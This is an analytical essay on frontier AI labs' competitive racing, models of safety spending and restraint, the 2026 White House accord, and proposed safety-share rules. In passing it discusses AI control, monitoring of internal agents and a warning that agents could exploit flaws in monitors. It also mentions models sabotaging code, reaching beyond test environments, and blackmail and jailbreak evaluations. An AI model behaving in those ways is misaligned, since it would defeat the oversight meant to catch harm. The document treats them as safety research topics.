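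In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how two firms might slow their research without an agreement. In their model, safety advances at a steady speed, and a disaster that would harm both firms becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. If the hazard is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can happen, and at high levels restraint is stable but racing is not. Under restraint, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

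Suppose that racing at full speed would make both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and that safety advances half as fast as a firm can race. Slowing down to match safety then lowers the firms' profit growth by about 10 percentage points a year. Two firms that are level with each other would be better off slowing down only if racing ahead of safety carried a hazard of at least 0.1 a year, which is roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year.

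In this model, a lab has more influence over the danger than the cancellation effect implies. The danger depends on how far the leading lab is ahead of safety, so if that lab pauses, both it and its rival are safer. A secure lead can therefore make a lab slow down. But restraint is harder to sustain if labs can hide their progress for a while, because one could build a large lead before the other noticed.

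### How labs have reacted to each other

The success of ChatGPT is the most familiar case of one lab's progress prompting others to act. Choi and colleagues say it sparked fierce competition among companies including Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon. But those companies were reacting to a popular product, so their reaction doesn't show how labs respond to a rival's bigger research budget.

Emery and colleagues give an older example from outside the industry, the American project to build a nuclear bomb during the Second World War. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay while scientists did more calculations. The scientists showed that this was improbable, but the work went ahead despite remaining worries, partly because officials were uncertain about Germany's progress. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's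 account that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose.

The events of 2026 mostly suggest the opposite. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the leading labs to racing drivers under a caution flag, who all slow down and may not overtake. The labs had no formal agreement, although the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh recount that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Gan points out that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed that month sets no limit on speed.

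On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards. Anthropic also began a trial of waiting 14 days after training ends before using a new frontier model for research on improving future models. Within hours, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a report by the Chinese-language technology outlet InfoQ.

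OpenAI had published a new safety framework on November 18, so its statement was not purely a reaction to Anthropic. Some readers quoted by InfoQ thought both companies wanted protection from competition with Google, open-source developers or China. In the article by UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita offers the less cynical explanation that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A lab that delays alone gets less help from its rivals, which slow down only partway in Gan's model.

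Public support for slowing down also hasn't meant smaller budgets. By You's figures, Anthropic's compute spending kept growing quickly in the third quarter of 2026, when the labs seemed to be easing off. A rival that judged Anthropic's intentions by its spending would have seen little sign of restraint.

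## How much does a higher safety share help if labs keep racing?

A higher safety share lowers risk even in a race, but labs offset part of the gain by going faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three competing labs. If all three raise their safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Keeping the 5% share but accepting one research limit that binds every lab would instead lower it to 6%.

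### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

The labs go through the 18-month takeoff period described earlier, each on its own chips. Each lab chooses a research share and keeps to it throughout. Gan fixes the safety share, and customers get the rest. A lab's payoff is

payoff = *e*^(−*H*) × *e*^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *pΠ*)

Here *H* is the cumulative hazard from all three labs, so *e*^(−*H*) is the probability that no catastrophe occurs. *T* is the month in which the lab finishes, and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month, which makes later payoffs worth less. A surviving lab is worth *B* however the race ends. It also has a chance *p* of winning a prize *Π* for commercial leadership. Gan sets *Π* at three times *B*.

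A head start improves a lab's chances of winning the race but doesn't guarantee a win. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three labs are level.

Suppose the labs are level and *B* is 1, so each expects to be worth 1 + 3/3 = 2 if it survives. If one lab takes a month longer than the others, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to 31.7%. That lowers its expected worth by 2.5%, from 2 to 1.95, and discounting takes off another 0.25%. The lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0275.

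But one lab's models produce only a third of the hazard, so a delay at one lab can lower the total by 0.0275 only if the same delay at all three would lower it by 0.0825. Gan states the threshold in this form, as 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all three labs wait together, so their chances of winning the prize don't change and they lose only the 0.25% discount. They would then accept any month of delay that lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, or 0.25% a month. Racing labs turn down delays that would lower the hazard by up to 33 times as much.

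In the baseline, an extra month removes more hazard when labs are moving fast. Racing labs settle at a research share of 50% because an extra month there removes 8.3% of the hazard. Under a common rule, they keep slowing down until an extra month removes only 0.25%. The research share is then 0.06% and the takeoff period lasts 69 months, which is close to a halt in capability research. A milder rule that delayed the finish by at most 12 months would leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

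Labs race this fast only because the prize and the hazard externality reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it causes needs only a third as much reward to take a given risk. If the prize went to a lab at random, labs would put 0.33% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard it caused, they would put 3.1% of their compute into research, and the probability would be 33%.

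Gan assumed that labs would race at a 50% research share, then chose how much a head start matters so that labs would settle on it, so the 50% isn't a prediction. The 18 months and the 75% are also assumptions, as before, and the results depend heavily on how long the takeoff period lasts. If the takeoff period lasted 12 months at full speed and a head start mattered just as much, labs would put 95% of their compute into research, the most they could with 5% in safety.

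### Why labs give back some of the gain

The table shows what happens when Gan imposes a higher safety share on every lab. Gan reports all the probabilities except those in the column for research held at 50%, which follow from the same equations.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Left for customers | Catastrophe, racing | Catastrophe, research held at 50% | Catastrophe, common rule |
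|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 65% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 46% | 4.1% |

If labs kept research at 50%, a 25% safety share would lower the probability of catastrophe by 29 percentage points. Labs speed up instead, which cancels about a quarter of that reduction and leaves it at 21 points.

The labs speed up because safety research makes haste less dangerous but no less rewarding. When labs know more about safety, less hazard remains, so an extra month of delay removes less of it. At a research share of 50%, a month of delay is now worth less than the 8.3% that a racing lab demands, while a head start still brings the same chance of the prize. Each lab therefore adds research until a month of delay is worth 8.3% again, much as a driver with better brakes might go faster. At a 25% safety share, the labs run out of chips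 before they reach that point, so they would speed up further and lose more of the safety gain if they could.

Labs respond similarly when safety research becomes more productive. If each hour of safety research produced 1.5 times as much knowledge and labs held their research share at 50%, the probability would fall to 51%. But racing labs would raise that share to 78%, leaving the probability at 59%. Across the improvements that Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26–34% of the gain.

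Labs also race harder when safety research is less productive. If that research produced only three quarters as much knowledge, waiting would achieve so little that labs would put 95% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would reach 89%. So a lab might hurry because it thinks safety is going well or because it thinks waiting is pointless.

The real offset may be smaller. In Gan's payoff, a lab loses nothing when it takes chips away from customers, so labs with a 25% safety share can leave customers with none. A real lab needs revenue to pay for its chips, so it would probably take some of the extra safety compute from research rather than from customers. The race would then speed up less than in the table, or might even slow down.

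Gan also has to hold the safety share fixed, because a lab that could choose it would move customers' compute into safety without giving anything up. So the model can't show whether competition would push labs to cut safety, which was the main worry in the earlier race models. It measures how much a given share helps when every lab has it.

As in Gan's single-lab model, safety learning doesn't grow with a lab's total compute. If it did, waiting would be more valuable, because a slower lab would reach each level of capability with more compute for safety. It isn't clear whether racing labs would then slow down.

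Some changes to the race itself lower risk as much as raising the safety share fivefold does. The safety share is 5% in every row of this table.

| Race | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
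| Three labs, a head start matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Two racing labs that spend 5% on safety are about as safe as three that spend 25%. This is because, with only one rival, each lab has less to gain from hurrying and bears half the danger instead of a third. Having fewer labs to cause an accident plays no part, since Gan keeps the total hazard at a given speed the same however many labs there are. The baseline also depends heavily on the importance of a head start, which nobody has measured. Halving that importance lowers the probability by more than raising the safety share to 25% does.

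### If the danger is lower to begin with

Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing lab then accepts a month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 1.7%, about seven times the reduction labs would demand under a common rule. The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the original calculation.

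Gan doesn't report results for higher safety shares in this case, but they are easy to work out. The hazard and the threshold for accepting delay shrink in the same proportion, so racing labs again choose research shares of 58.9% and 75%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to about 21% with a 10% safety share, and to about 15% with a 25% share. Raising the share to 25% reduces the risk almost half as much as a common rule does, compared with less than a third as much when the starting risk is 75%. A higher safety share therefore looks like a better alternative to slowing down when AI is less dangerous.

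Gan has to make the contest much weaker to keep labs at a 50% research share in this case. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.12 instead of 2.5. If the contest stayed as strong as in the main case, labs facing the lower danger would put 95% of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 30%.

If the starting risk is below about 12%, labs would exceed a 50% research share even with no prize for speed, because they would rather have their payoff sooner. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. A lab whose leaders agreed would have little reason of its own to slow down in this model.

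### When one lab slows down alone

Gan calculates how much the risk falls from 75% when a single lab holds back while its rivals choose their own speed, and compares this with holding every lab to the same research share.

| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab slows | Catastrophe, every lab slows | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
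| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

If one lab slows to the level of the common rule, the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, to 57%. Raising all three labs' safety shares to 25% lowers it by only slightly more, 21 points. The other two labs also slow down a little, because they no longer have to worry about the lab that held back. Each now has almost an even chance of the prize, so a further month's lead adds slightly less to its expected worth.

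With three labs, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab is worth without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Gan's baseline is exactly at this threshold, so only a large cut has much effect on rivals.

By Gan's formulas, a lab that holds back lowers its chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%. Its payoff falls by about a fifth, even though a catastrophe becomes less likely. Its rivals' payoffs more than double, because they face less danger and one fewer serious competitor.

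A voluntary promise by all three labs wouldn't last in this model either. If all three kept to the 0.06% share, each would get more than three times its payoff from racing. But a lab that broke the promise and returned to 50% would have a 96% chance of winning the prize. Its payoff would rise by a further 40%, while the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 40%. The other labs couldn't respond, because each lab in the model chooses its research share only once.

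### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to for their frontier models. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk that they hack into outside systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems. Three of the signatories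 had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its text states that turning the four layers into law may make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

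Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it leaves every lab free to choose its research share. A lab gains as much as before from finishing a month sooner, so it still demands a hazard reduction of 8.3% before it accepts a month of delay. Writing the four layers into law would make the audits compulsory but wouldn't change that calculation.

Audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more or better safety work. If they raised every lab's safety share to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in the model would be 54%. That assumption is generous, since the accord doesn't set a safety share. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. A lab could satisfy all four layers without moving any chips to safety research.

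Gan's model may also understate the value of the audits. It has no auditors or board committees, so it leaves out the benefit of catching a faulty AI system before the lab uses it. Fixing what an auditor finds also takes time, and a board that insisted on repairs before the next training run would slow its lab down. The accord requires labs to fix problems but doesn't require them to stop research until they do.

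In the model, labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would move all the labs forward together, so each would take into account all the danger it added. Real labs publish late and keep much of their research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, which would benefit from publication.

### When faster safety progress encourages restraint

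In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress makes it easier for competitors to hold back. The two firms in their model are in danger only when the leader gets ahead of safety, and holding back means that the leader waits for safety, or for its rival, to catch up.

Two cutoffs for the hazard determine whether the firms race or pace. If *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, they are

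lower cutoff = (1 − *g*) × profit growth when both firms race

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*) × profit growth from a firm's own progress

These results hold when the hazard is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. Suppose a firm's own progress at top speed raises its profits by 50% a year, and a racing rival cuts that growth by 30 percentage points, to 20%. If safety moves at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.10 and 0.25 a year.

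Below 0.10, both firms prefer racing, as in the earlier example with the same numbers. Above 0.25, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because avoiding the danger would be worth more than the growth it gave up, at a rate of 25 points a year. Between the cutoffs, each firm wants to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. The same risks and profits could therefore lead both firms to race or both to slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do.

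Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with safety can move faster than before and so give up less by not racing. If safety moved at 80% of top speed, the cutoffs would be 0.04 and 0.10. A hazard of 0.15 a year, which could previously have led to either racing or pacing, would then rule out a permanent race.

Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms don't get as far ahead of safety. This opposing effect resembles the offset in Gan's model. Fudenberg and Koh show that the smaller sacrifice matters at least as much as this effect, provided that the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply as firms pull further ahead. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows with the distance, racing remains a stable outcome if the hazard rises slowly enough, even when safety moves almost as fast as the firms can.

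Much of the disagreement comes from whether firms can avoid danger entirely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms face no danger as long as their capabilities don't get ahead of safety, so progress on safety raises the speed at which they can safely advance, and they have a reason not to exceed it. In Gan's model, every speed carries some danger. More safety knowledge reduces the danger at every speed but doesn't shrink the prize for finishing first.

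The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also watch each other and change speed at any time. If one races ahead, the other can respond by racing, and that threat can deter both. Gan's labs can't make this threat because they can't change their research shares. Real labs can change course, which makes Gan's conclusion that voluntary restraint would collapse look too strong. But they can also hide some of their progress. If a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model does so for six months while safety moves at half of top speed, it can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing can then hold only if the period of secrecy is short enough.

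Audits might therefore help slow the race in a way that Gan's model leaves out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside a lab could shorten the delay before rivals learn what the lab has built. This works only if rivals learn what the evaluator finds, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

The amount of money at stake also matters. Gan's 75% probability over 18 months corresponds to an average hazard of about 0.9 a year, which is far above both cutoffs in the example, so firms facing it should slow down. But if profits grew five times as fast, the cutoffs would be 0.5 and 1.25, and the same hazard would fall between them. The comparison is loose because the two models define the hazard differently, but it suggests that a very profitable race could continue at levels of danger that would stop a less profitable one.

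Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps racing, because waiting would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to danger. A lab that puts off safety work until its models are very capable may therefore no longer benefit from slowing down.

Their result is about the speed of safety progress, not either firm's safety share. In their model, safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend, and both benefit equally. A higher safety share at one lab would encourage restraint at both only if that lab's findings also made the other lab's models safer.

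## Does one lab's safety spending make other labs safer?

It does if the lab publishes what it learns and other labs use it. The case for judging labs by amount is strongest for this kind of spending, because a published result can protect every lab's models, and a bigger safety budget pays for more results whatever share of the lab's spending it is. But a lot of safety spending protects only the lab that pays for it.

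### Shared and local safety work

When a lab publishes training methods, evaluations or interpretability tools for understanding what happens inside a model, other labs can use them. Other labs benefit much less when a lab monitors its own AI agents, guards its model weights or tests its models before release. If Large catches one of its models sabotaging code, Small's models are no safer. Such local work still protects everyone else from Large's models.

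Many projects are partly shared and partly local. Large can publish the design of a monitor, but Small has to pay to run it. Results may also lose value when they move to another setting. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider's safety training helps all the firms, while each firm's own training helps only that firm. The amount of safety data that effectively protects a firm is

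effective data = own data + (provider's data + 1)^*ρ*

A low *ρ* means that the provider's data transfer poorly to the firm. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth about 100 of the firm's own. The provider may invest too little in safety because the firms don't pay it for the full benefit. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that frontier labs do too little safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to rivals.

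Published work also helps only if rivals adopt it. One method that spread is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it before Anthropic existed. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of the company's later safety methods would have been impossible without it. But RLHF also makes chatbots more useful, which gave labs a commercial reason to copy it, so its spread doesn't show that they would adopt a safety method that costs money without improving the product. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, objects that the company never discusses whether other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

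### Large and Small with shared results

Suppose Large and Small each publish half of their safety work, and the published work is equally useful to both labs. The table shows the danger index with both exponents set to 1.

| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Own safety work | $300 million | $150 million |
| Received from the other lab | $75 million | $150 million |
| Total | $375 million | $300 million |
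| Danger index without sharing | 32.3 | 2.3 |
| Danger index with sharing | 25.9 | 1.2 |

Sharing makes both labs safer, but Small gains more, so the ratio of Large's hazard to Small's rises from 14 to 22. The break-even value of *α*/*β*, below which Large is the safer lab, falls from 0.21 to 0.07. If the labs shared everything, each would benefit from $450 million of safety work, and Large would be more dangerous than Small at any positive *α*. So as more results spread, the amount a lab spends on safety becomes a better measure of its contribution to everyone's safety but a worse measure of which lab is safer.

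A careful small lab that publishes its safety work may do most of its good by making its rivals safer. If Small adds $100 million to its safety budget and publishes half of the extra work, the two labs' combined score falls by 3.3. About nine tenths of that fall is at Large, where most of the danger is.

Sharing also changes how twenty Smalls compare with one Large. The Smalls had a combined score of 47 when they shared nothing. If each published half of its safety work, their score would drop to 4.4, far below Large's 32. Even if nine tenths of the published work were duplicates, the score would be 31. But competitors may not share so freely because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a race gives developers a reason to keep research secret. Labs that did share might also use some of the added safety to go faster, as they do in Gan's racing model.

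### The argument that safety research needs frontier models

If shared research is so valuable, a lab might justify enormous capabilities spending by the safety research it makes possible. Anthropic's case for working at the frontier can be laid out in four steps:

1. Researchers learn to make AI safe mainly through experiments on real models.
2. Some of the most important experiments need the most capable models.
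3. Safety research therefore needs organisations that work with such models and give priority to safety.
4. To work with such models, these organisations have to build them, which takes large capabilities spending.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the second step. The most serious problems may appear only in models near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their answers. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from those models.

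These reasons are plausible, but they don't apply to all safety research. Some of it can be done on small models, so a lab behind the frontier can do it and publish the results. Anthropic's own interpretability work had its early successes on small language models. The company also planned to train harmful traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, so that it could study those traits safely.

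The fourth step is weaker, because researchers can study a model without building it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), independent researchers Wang, Han and colleagues tested up to 22 models from nine developers over the internet. This kind of access is enough to test how a model behaves, but usually not to examine its inner workings, try a different training method or study it before release. Wang and colleagues also couldn't fully control which version of a model they were testing.

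Labs could offer outsiders deeper access, as Anthropic did with METR's team, but each lab decides what to offer. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) promised outside researchers more data on how people use AI, research on new security risks and details of how AI speeds up its own work. That list doesn't include model weights or unreleased models. Anthropic's other reply is that somebody has to build safety research into real products quickly, which takes an organisation with experience in both research and product development. Outside access can't replace that experience, although a lab could hire people who have it.

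The other main objection is that a safety-minded lab at the frontier speeds up the race. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap to publicly available models had narrowed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a faster race leaves researchers less time to learn from each model, and that a test that shows a model is dangerous has little value if the lab can't stop.

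Whether adding another frontier lab reduces danger depends a lot on how many labs already exist and how much safety work they share. Suppose several labs of Large's size share no safety work, and an otherwise identical newcomer publishes half of its own. With both exponents at 1, the newcomer adds 32.3 to the combined danger score but lowers each rival's score by 10.8, from 32.3 to 21.6. With three rivals the two effects cancel out, and with more than three the newcomer lowers the combined score. But if three rivals already publish half of their safety work, the newcomer raises the combined score by about 7%.

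So the argument from frontier access is strongest for a lab that shares a lot in an industry that shares little. The calculation favors the newcomer because it assumes that rivals adopt everything useful, that the newcomer's research duplicates none of theirs, and that they don't speed up in response. The argument also doesn't establish how much capabilities spending is enough. A lab could use it to justify having a frontier model to study, but not every further dollar spent making the next one stronger.

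### Safety work that advances capabilities

A safety budget can also pay for work that makes models more capable. Anthropic, for example, distinguishes capability research, "alignment capabilities" (new methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (checking whether those methods work). It counts RLHF as alignment capabilities and defends it as real safety research. Money spent on RLHF would therefore appear in the safety amount, even though some of it has the same effect as capabilities spending.

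In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks simply measure capability. For each of 26 chat models, they combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score, which captured 71% of the variation between models. They then correlated each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means more capable models tended to be less safe.

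| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

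The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the first three benchmarks are hardly distinct from capability tests. A lab could train a bigger model, score higher on all three and present the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

Those models are now old, and later studies have looked more at dangerous behaviour. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, a general knowledge score had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). When the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, although both changes could be due to chance.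 *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and avoiding dangerous actions. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) describes cases where safety fell as reasoning improved.

Capabilities spending therefore doesn't reliably produce this kind of safety as a by-product, so there is still work for the safety budget to fund. But outsiders would struggle to tell from benchmarks whether that work is succeeding. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of 18 models on one benchmark and the worst on another. The first benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. On a third measure, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models tested.

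Gan's single-lab model gives an idea of how much harm it does if safety work also advances capabilities. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, and the lab raises its safety share from 5% to 14.5% by taking compute from customers. Gan reports the first two results below, and the others are rough calculations from the same equations.

| What the extra compute does | Probability of catastrophe |
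|---|---|
| Improves safety only | 58% |
| Improves safety and counts as a fifth as much capability research | 59% |
| Improves safety and counts fully as capability research | About 61% |
| Advances capabilities only | About 77% |

Safety work's side effect on capabilities matters little here because half of the lab's compute already goes to capability research. Even if safety work advanced capabilities as much as capability research does, progress would be only about 8% faster. The risk is much higher when work labelled as safety doesn't improve safety. A critic should therefore worry less about safety projects that also make models more useful than about those that only make models more useful.

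Safety work can also advance capabilities, and this side effect matters more at a lab with a small capabilities budget. If all of each lab's safety work also counted as capabilities spending, Large's danger score would rise by 3% and Small's by 43%. The side effect also matters more when a lab publishes the work, because rivals then get the capability gains as well as the safety gains.

### Work that labs would have done anyway

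Safety spending can also add less than it seems to because it replaces other safety spending. Suppose a charity pays $10 million for research that Large would have funded anyway. Large ends up no safer and has an extra $10 million. If it kept its usual proportions, it would spend $9.7 million of that on things other than safety. If the research replaces only $5 million of Large's own spending, the charity adds $5 million of safety work. The same applies when one lab publishes results and its rivals cut their own research.

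Labs are most likely to have done safety work anyway if it is profitable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of stopping chatbots from inventing facts, whereas preventing rare catastrophes brings no reliable commercial advantage. The paper also cites a survey of machine learning experts in which about 70% wanted safety research to get more priority. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased AI. This suggests that they thought work on catastrophic risks was the most neglected, and extra money for that work is the least likely to replace a lab's own.

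Safety work could also reduce the pressure for more safety work. A visible failure alarms the public, and companies and governments respond with more precautions. If outside researchers prevent the failure, they may also prevent that response, leaving later safety about where it would have been without their work. But it would be reckless to rely on failures as warnings once AI systems are capable enough to take control, because a failure might then leave no one able to respond. Even before then, a failure can hurt people without leading to useful action.

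Substitution does not always cancel out the benefit, either. Published research can increase a rival's safety spending as well as replace it, because a lab that ran no monitor might start running one if monitors became cheaper. The size of each effect is unknown. A safety dollar probably adds most when it funds work that labs have little commercial reason to do, such as research on catastrophic risks or ways to verify an international agreement.

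### What a small safety budget can buy

*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains how a small safety budget can achieve a lot even at a lab whose leaders care little about catastrophe. The budget is the limited amount of usefulness a lab is willing to give up for safety. People who want more safety can try to increase that budget, or they can develop techniques that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness.

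Suppose Large's leaders are unconcerned but agree to spend $30 million a year on safety to keep valued engineers who threaten to quit. The engineers decide how to spend it, and they pick the measures that remove the most hazard per dollar. They might spend $10 million on monitoring AI agents inside the company, which removes 20% of the hazard, and $20 million on restricting what those agents can access, which removes 15% of the rest. Together, these measures reduce the hazard by 32%. If the remaining $270 million of Large's safety budget removed another 20% of the rest, the total reduction would be 46%, so the first tenth of the money would have achieved 70% of the benefit.

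The same reasoning applies to a lab that cares about safety but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. Redwood Research argues that a bigger lead can increase this lab's safety budget, because the lab values each further gain in capability less and can forgo more of them. The effect is weaker in practice because new capabilities spread to rivals through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

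The argument fails when the pressure comes from people who can't tell which measures work. A lab that wants to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. The $30 million might then pay for impressive reports and remove almost none of the hazard. This is one reason Redwood Research favours AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from an AI that is trying to cause it. Outsiders can check control measures more reliably than whether a model's goals are good, so control measures are harder for an insincere lab to fake.

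Cheap measures may not stay effective as models improve. A reader of the post warned that AI agents with better hacking skills could exploit security flaws in the monitors. Redwood Research still thinks a few people using cheap techniques inside labs are reasonably likely to be an important source of safety. But the post's author has become less enthusiastic about relying on this approach and now puts more weight on getting companies to make bigger sacrifices.

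## Which rules and measures follow from this?

A rule can require a minimum safety share, limit capability research or its speed, or limit the estimated risk. A lab could comply with any of these without making a catastrophe less likely, although some are easier to get around than others.

### Minimum safety shares

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", according to Fortune (2024). Because the 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured, the promise was for a fixed amount, about 20,000 H100s based on Epoch AI's estimates, rather than a share that would grow with the company.

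The rest of the wording is ambiguous too. OpenAI might have meant that the team would have 20,000 chips to itself for four years, or that the team would get a fifth of one year's computing spread over four years, which would be 5,000 chips at a time.

The team didn't get either. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that OpenAI never gave it the promised compute. The company disbanded the team in May 2024.

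An ongoing share avoids the problem with "to date". Gan reports that in 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic would have to increase its share more than fivefold, from 6% of its research compute to a third. But "ethical use" is broad, and a lab could meet much of the target with work on biased or offensive answers, which has little to do with catastrophe.

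The next table shows how these rules would work at a fast-growing lab. Large starts with $4 billion of research compute, $240 million of it for safety, and quadruples its research compute in a year. The last two columns give its year-end hazard as a multiple of its starting hazard, calculated from the danger index with research compute in place of total spending.

| Rule | Safety research | Capability research | Hazard if *α* = 1 and *β* = 1 | Hazard if *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.3 |
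|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the share stays at 6% | $0.96 billion | $15.04 billion | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| A fifth of the original compute | $0.80 billion | $15.20 billion | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| A third of all research compute | $5.33 billion | $10.67 billion | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| Capability research capped at its original amount | $0.96 billion | $3.76 billion | 0.25 | 0.66 |

A pledge like OpenAI's would more than triple Large's safety research at first. After a year of fourfold growth, it would be a smaller share than the 6% Large was already spending.

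The choice between a one-third share and a cap depends on how well safety spending works. If doubling the amount spent on safety halves the hazard, the one-third share lowers the hazard more than the cap does. If safety spending is much less effective, the cap still lowers the hazard, but the hazard rises slightly under the one-third share because capability research still almost triples.

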